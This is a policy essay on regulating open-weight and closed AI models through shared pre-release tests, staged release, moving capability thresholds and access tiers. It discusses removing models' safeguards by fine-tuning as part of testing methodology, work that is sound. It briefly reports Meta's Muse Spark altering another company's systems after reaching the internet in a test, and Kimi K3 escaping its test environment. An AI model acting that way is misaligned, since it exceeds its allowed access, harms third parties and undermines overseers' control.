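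The case for location checks on data-centre chips is fairly good, provided the law keeps them out of personal devices and forbids collecting any other data. They would make existing chip controls harder to evade, with a modest loss of privacy. The case for controlling what a chip may run is much weaker. It would require monitoring or licensing a great deal of lawful computing and take years to have much effect, because the chips already in use lack these controls and can run Kimi today.

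## How could one set of rules cover both kinds of model?

Governments can do fairly little about a model once people have saved copies of it, so rules that cover both open and closed models would have to impose many of their requirements before release. Legislators would also have to decide what treating the two kinds equally means.

### Three meanings of equal treatment

The simplest approach is to give every developer the same duties. Suppose a law requires developers to monitor how people use their models and to be able to switch them off. Anthropic can comply, but Moonshot can't once it has published Kimi's weights, so the law would in effect ban open releases. Critics feared that early drafts of California's SB 1047 would do this. Legislators could keep only the duties that everyone can meet, such as testing, but then hosted services wouldn't have to monitor use, just because nobody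 can monitor a downloaded copy.

Equal treatment could also mean setting the same limit on remaining risk, which is the harm people could still do with a model despite its safeguards. Developers could choose how to stay below the limit. A closed developer would rely mostly on filters and account checks, while an open developer would have to publish a less dangerous model. This approach is difficult because it requires someone to measure the risk.

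One set of rules could require the same test for both kinds of model before release, but impose different duties afterwards. Testers would estimate what harm people could do with each model in the form released to them. If a closed model passed, its host would have to monitor use, fix faults and close abusive accounts. If an open-weight model passed, its developer would have to document it, look for dangerous variants on public sites and pass on reports of harm.

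Giving open and closed models the same test but different duties afterwards looks the most practical, because it doesn't require open developers to do anything impossible and still uses the controls available to a closed model's host. The test still needs a pass mark, and the obvious candidate is the same limit on remaining risk for both.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that 100 harmful attempts a year would succeed with a certain model if it had no safeguards. One company offers the model as a closed service and blocks 90% of these attempts. Another publishes an equally capable model with safeguards in the weights, which block only 20% because most attackers remove them. If $A$ is the number of attempts that would succeed without safeguards and $s$ is the share that the safeguards block, the remaining harm is

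$$H = A(1 - s).$$

The closed service leaves $100 \times 0.1 = 10$ successful attempts, and the open model leaves $100 \times 0.8 = 80$. If the regulator sets the limit at 10, the closed service passes and the open model fails. To pass, the open model could enable only

$$A = \frac{10}{1 - 0.2} = 12.5$$

attempts before safeguards, an eighth as many as the closed one. If somebody then posts a version with no refusals at all, $s$ falls to about zero and the open model's limit falls to 10.

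If the law imposed the same duty on every developer, such as blocking 90% of harmful attempts, it would bar an open model that enabled only 5 attempts, 4 of them successful, even though more attempts succeed with the closed service.

So far the example leaves out what criminals can already download. Assume that anyone who succeeds with an older public model would also succeed with the new one. The new open model then adds only the difference:

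| Attempts that already succeed with public models | Attempts the new open model adds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80 |
| 40 | 40 |
| 72 | 8 |
| 80 (an equally capable model is public) | 0 |

In practice the added harm would fall almost to zero, but not all the way, since the new model might be cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune. The closed service's safeguards also achieve less in the last case, because at least 70 of the 90 attempts they block would succeed with the public model.

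A regulator therefore has to say whether its limit applies to total harm or added harm. With a limit of 10 on total harm, the open model in the last row fails, even though blocking it would prevent almost no harm. With a limit of 10 on added harm, it passes, but so would a long series of models that each added 9. Nobody knows the real values of $A$ and $s$ for any model, so regulators would have to work from tests.

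### Testing what people will actually get

A fair test has to begin with a description of the attacker. Zhang recommends writing it before the test, as researchers do with the plan for a medical trial. Otherwise a developer could decide after seeing the results that it had only been worried about amateur attackers.

For a closed model, testers would attack the service as customers get it, with its filters and account checks on. They would try jailbreaks and, if the company sells a fine-tuning service, use it to try to remove the model's refusals. For an open model, they would take the weights, strip out the refusals, train the model on hostile data and connect it to useful tools. Tse and colleagues would also have testers compress the model, edit it directly and merge it with others. They cite evidence that removing safeguards increases a model's dangerous abilities more as models get larger,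 so testing only the version with safeguards would understate the danger most for the largest models.

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the American company Thinking Machines describes how it tested its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small before publishing them. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access and fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. These versions did about as well as existing open models on tasks related to hacking and to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

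This is decent evidence, though Thinking Machines was judging its own product. The company's fine-tuning also aimed to make the models compliant, a milder attack than OpenAI's attempt to train gpt-oss to be better at hacking and biology.

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how developers had tested 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Most families met none of the paper's four criteria for tests suited to open release, and only one met all four.

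A closed model should arguably also undergo the test for open models, because somebody might steal its weights. The company's right to sell hosted access needn't depend on the result, but regulators could use it to set how securely the company must store the weights.

If a closed service fails the test, its developer can improve the filters, restrict the service to vetted customers and try again. If an open-weight model fails, its developer can retrain it on filtered data or publish a weaker model. The developer can also keep the stronger model on its own servers and offer it as a service, which may well pass even though the download failed.

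Many test results will fall between a pass and a failure. Zhang quotes machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In February 2026 Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A host can accept some of this doubt because it can act on what it learns later, but the same doubt gives an open developer a reason to delay publication.

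### Staged release

A developer can delay publication without keeping the model from everyone. Under staged release, it widens access step by step and checks at each step whether to go further. A full sequence, based mainly on Thinking Machines' proposal, would look like this:

1. Defenders, such as software companies and security teams, get hosted access and use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have it.
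2. Vetted defenders fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, for example to build tools that detect attacks.
3. Vetted safety researchers examine its internals.
4. The public gets hosted access, and the developer watches for misuse.
5. The developer publishes the weights.

Closed developers already use the first steps of a staged release. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organisations so that they could prepare their defences. One set of rules could therefore require these steps for both kinds of model and add conditions for releasing the weights, which only open developers do. Z.ai has shown that a company can follow the early steps and still release its weights. According to Tse and colleagues, it first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and released the weights after finishing its safety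 evaluations.

For the researchers' stage, Özcan and colleagues suggest letting approved researchers download the weights, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data only with people it has checked. But if one of them leaks the file, the model is public. They also describe sandboxes, in which researchers work with a model without obtaining its weights. Sandboxes seem the better default for the most dangerous models, although they would make some research on a model's internals awkward.

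In all of these cases, the developer decides when to move to the next stage, but no one has settled what evidence it should need. Thinking Machines admits that it doesn't yet know what should justify moving on or how to measure whether defenders are ready. For a model that is good at hacking, one sensible measure would be how many of the flaws it found in widely used software have since been fixed. If the evidence is bad, the model stays at its current stage, and the developer can narrow access again at any stage before the last.

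In a staged release, little visible misuse during public hosted access is weak evidence that publishing the weights would be safe, because a competent criminal won't use a service that keeps records to plan an attack if the weights are coming out in two months. The stages are more useful for giving defenders time, as long as they don't last so long that a rival publishes an equivalent model first.

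### Thresholds that move with the best public model

If the harm a model adds depends on what is already public, the level of ability that triggers a full review could depend on it too. The AI Diffusion Rule would have raised its compute threshold for closed weights to reflect what was already public, and a regulator could do the same with abilities. Every few months, it would fine-tune the best downloadable models, test them for each kind of danger and publish the scores. A new model would need a full review only if it scored higher. Otherwise, its developer would just submit a short comparison.

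The regulator would need a separate threshold for each danger. As an invented example, suppose the best public models score 60 in hacking and 30 in biology. A new open model that scores 40 in hacking and 45 in biology would need a full review for biology only. Averaging the two scores would hide the new model's higher biology score, because its average is 42.5 and the public models' is 45.

Thinking Machines used roughly this standard for Inkling and also considered whether the model's ability to handle images and sound might make existing dangers easier to exploit. Tse and colleagues instead base the scrutiny a release needs on how the new model compares with the best closed models. They recommend the most intensive testing and an outside audit if it surpasses them, standard tests if it matches them, and lighter measures if it is well behind.

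Comparing a release with the closed frontier could miss the releases that matter most. Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models in July 2026, yet it was the first model with soon-to-be-public weights that could complete a simulated attack on a company network. It would clearly have needed a full review if it had been compared with the best public model. Tse and colleagues also want developers to compare a model with tools that are already available, so a careful developer might still catch such a case.

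The main problem with a moving threshold is that each careless release raises it for everyone. A regulator could limit this by also requiring every developer to run the full tests on models above a fixed level, whatever is already public. The regulator would refuse a release only if the model added to what people could already download. The public frontier could still rise, but officials would at least know how far it had risen.

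The threshold could also rise because society has become harder to attack. Tse and colleagues mention mandatory checks by companies that make DNA to order, which would hinder anyone trying to act on a model's advice about viruses. A model that fails one year might reasonably pass the next because defences have improved or because a rival has made the restriction pointless.

### Tiers by capability

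Some proposals sort models into tiers and give each tier its own terms of access. Toh and Jain's version is the most formal. Tier 1 models are for learning, and anyone may download them. Tier 2 models are for research and business, with identity checks and record-keeping requirements that become stricter as capability rises. Tier 3 holds models at or near the frontier, whose weights nobody may publish.

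They score each model on four axes: capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and demonstrated safety. The highest score decides the tier:

$$T = \max\{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S\}$$

Suppose a coding model scores 2 for capability and 1 for both its field and its use, but 3 for autonomy because it can act for long periods with authority to change things outside the conversation. The autonomy score alone puts it in Tier 3. This rule stops a developer from getting a dangerous model into a low tier by calling it educational, but it also means one pessimistic score is enough to keep a useful model closed.

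Toh and Jain also write their principle as a limit on risk. Let $X$ be the breadth of access, from 0 (none) to 1 (anyone may download the model anonymously), and let $K$ be the strength of the control that remains, which falls as $X$ rises. The regulator should allow the largest $X$ for which the expected risk $R$ stays within a fixed tolerance:

$$R(C, A, D, K) \leq R_{\max}$$

Here $C$, $A$ and $D$ stand for capability, autonomy and the consequences of failure. The formula sets the same limit on remaining risk for open and closed models, as in the invented example. But it has no term for what is already public, so an American company couldn't publish a frontier model even if Moonshot had published a better one the week before.

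Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds between tiers with experts in fields such as biosecurity, partly because formal standards bodies like ISO move too slowly. A developer could write a safety case, which states exactly what it claims about the model's safety and gives the supporting evidence and reasoning. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous to publish under any conditions.

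| | Tse and colleagues | Özcan and colleagues | Toh and Jain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Mainly the developer | The developer, using thresholds that safety institutes help to set | An independent public body |
| Evidence | Tests after hostile fine-tuning, comparison with existing models, and how well society could cope | Tests against specific threats, possibly in a safety case | Compute, benchmarks, tests of dangerous abilities, declared use and safety record |
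| Best outcome | Green zone: publish the weights | Publish the weights | Tier 1: publish the weights |
| Middle outcome | Yellow zone: staged or restricted release | Downloads for verified users, or a sandbox | Tier 2: open or restricted, depending on capability |
| Worst outcome | Red zone: suspend the release | Withhold the weights | Tier 3: vetted hosted access only |

Tse and colleagues' scheme would be the easiest to start, since it needs no new law or agency. Its weakness is that companies such as Z.ai, which helped write it, would usually assess their own models. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can recommend only measures by the wider community.

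The independent body Toh and Jain propose would remove the conflict of interest, but no such body exists. Their proposed ban on frontier downloads is much broader than the evidence on added risk supports. They also propose moving a model up a tier, at least provisionally, if testers can remove its safeguards. Testers can do that to nearly every open model, so a strict regulator could restrict even models with quite modest capabilities.

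Özcan and colleagues are vaguest about where to set the thresholds, which makes their proposal hard to criticise and hard to use. But they explain well why developers shouldn't each set their own. In 2025, Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as possibly dangerous for weapons development, while DeepSeek published a version of R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks with few constraints. Those benchmarks didn't measure the danger that worried Anthropic, so the scores don't prove that R1 was unsafe. But nobody outside the companies could tell whose judgment was right.

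Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* opposes export controls on open models but recommends a similar system. Each model's risks would be assessed, with an industry body or government agency overseeing the developer, and the riskiest models would be restricted to vetted researchers.

### Should the federal review include open models?

The American government's voluntary review could test both kinds of model, but in August 2026 officials reportedly limited it to closed ones.

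There are several reasons to leave open models out. Most open models trail the closed frontier, so reviewers have usually seen their abilities before. A 30-day review delays a release, and Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests the administration may want more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" because it depends on developers choosing to cooperate. A government check of a model's safeguards also seems rather pointless if anyone can remove them.

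MacCarthy thinks the review should cover open models anyway, and that Congress should eventually make it mandatory for both kinds. He argues that publishing weights is a business decision and shouldn't excuse a company from dealing with foreseeable risks. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet through a configuration mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. It would be odd to review only version 1.1, since Meta couldn't switch off version 1.2 once its weights were public.

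MacCarthy also points out that many risks come from ordinary use. An AI agent that misunderstands its instructions can do damage whether or not its weights are public. Security researchers reported that Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment too. Reviewing safeguards makes sense for these accidents, because an honest company has no reason to remove the safeguards.

He is less convincing on deliberate misuse. He answers the objection that criminals can strip out an open model's safeguards by saying they can do the same to closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. But a host can still shut down a model that a customer has fine-tuned on its servers. A better reply is that reviewers should test open models with the safeguards already removed. The current review isn't set up for this. According to Fortune (2026), officials asked companies to submit models in as close to their launch-ready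 form as possible, which suits closed models but not open ones, because users can remove an open model's safeguards after launch.

On balance, MacCarthy's case is stronger than the case for an exemption, at least for open models more capable than those people can already download. Officials may now accept part of it. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that they were considering extending the review to open models. Eight days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that officials were preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capability. That trigger would come rather late, since an American equivalent of Kimi K3 could still skip the review.

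The framework's secrecy is a separate problem, and adding open models would make it worse. Fortune reports that smaller and open-source laboratories fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the test questions but none to hide how the programme works. That seems right, because a small open developer can't prepare for a review if it doesn't know what would trigger one.

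### What if a foreign developer ignores the rules?

Suppose the United States adopts one of these designs and Moonshot publishes its next model without taking any notice.

Testing still has some value in that case because a government can run the tests itself, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3. They couldn't stop the release, but defenders got a few days' warning. Staged release is less useful because once a foreign model of equal ability is public, an American company halfway through its stages has little reason to continue, and defenders lose their head start.

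A moving threshold works best because Moonshot's release raises it, so American developers don't have to hold back models that add nothing new. The drawback is that the least careful developer in the world effectively sets the standard for everyone else. Fixed tiers work worst because they would keep restraining American companies even after this had stopped reducing risk. Toh and Jain concede that some developers will publish regardless, and claim only that tiers would make such releases rarer and more expensive.

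MacCarthy would pressure foreign developers by requiring them to comply with American safety rules before they could enter the American market. He adds that this would strengthen the United States' position in its talks with China on AI safety, which were due to begin in September. Moonshot sells hosted access abroad, so it could lose revenue. But its Kimi model is free to download, and a company that cared more about influence than American sales could accept the loss. The threat would probably work better on American cloud companies that want to offer Kimi than on Moonshot.

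### What if a small developer can't afford them?

A university or start-up may be able to train a useful open model but have no biosecurity expert to test it. One way to fill that gap is to give outside specialists early access, as the Swiss developers of Apertus did. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that Spiez Laboratory, part of Switzerland's civil protection office, examined what the model could do with chemical, biological and nuclear material. A defence ministry research centre assessed its overall risk, and a private security company tested its hacking ability. The developers also tested whether the model would help with weapons, disinformation and child sexual abuse, using both normal versions and versions with the refusals removed. Their safety and security lead then made a recommendation on whether to release it.

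Testing a model with its refusals removed is cheap, but it doesn't account for an attacker who teaches the model something new. The test is probably enough for a model well below the best public ones. A country without a lab like Spiez Laboratory could use another country's, and smaller developers would also save money if governments agreed on standard tests. The NTIA recommended in 2024 that the US government standardise testing and auditing methods as far as was reasonable.

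EU law offers a principle, proportionality, for deciding how much testing is enough. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that if two evaluations are equally effective, a regulator should prefer the less burdensome one. To apply this, regulators need to know how burdensome each test is and how much it reveals, so the paper recommends that researchers report both. If a two-day automated test predicted the result of a six-week expert study, a start-up could run the two-day test instead.

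The designs would cost small developers very different amounts. A moving threshold is the cheapest, because most small developers' models are weaker than the best public ones and would need only a short comparison. Staged release can be expensive because the developer has to host the model, check who its users are and monitor what they do. Özcan and colleagues accept that this takes continuing investment. A rule could let a cloud company run the stages for the developer, or exempt models that add nothing new. Tiers cost almost nothing for developers with models in the bottom tier, but a start-up with a model in a middle tier may have to pay for identity checks and record-keeping out of very little revenue.

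People who modify open models are the smallest developers, and no testing budget would cover everything they post. Casper and colleagues note that running fine-tuning attacks on thousands of models takes a lot of computing power, and that Hugging Face already struggles to find models that break its rules. A regulator could instead test the few dozen most downloaded variants of each major release. If those variants were much more dangerous than the original developer had predicted, the regulator could require a wider safety margin for that developer's next model.
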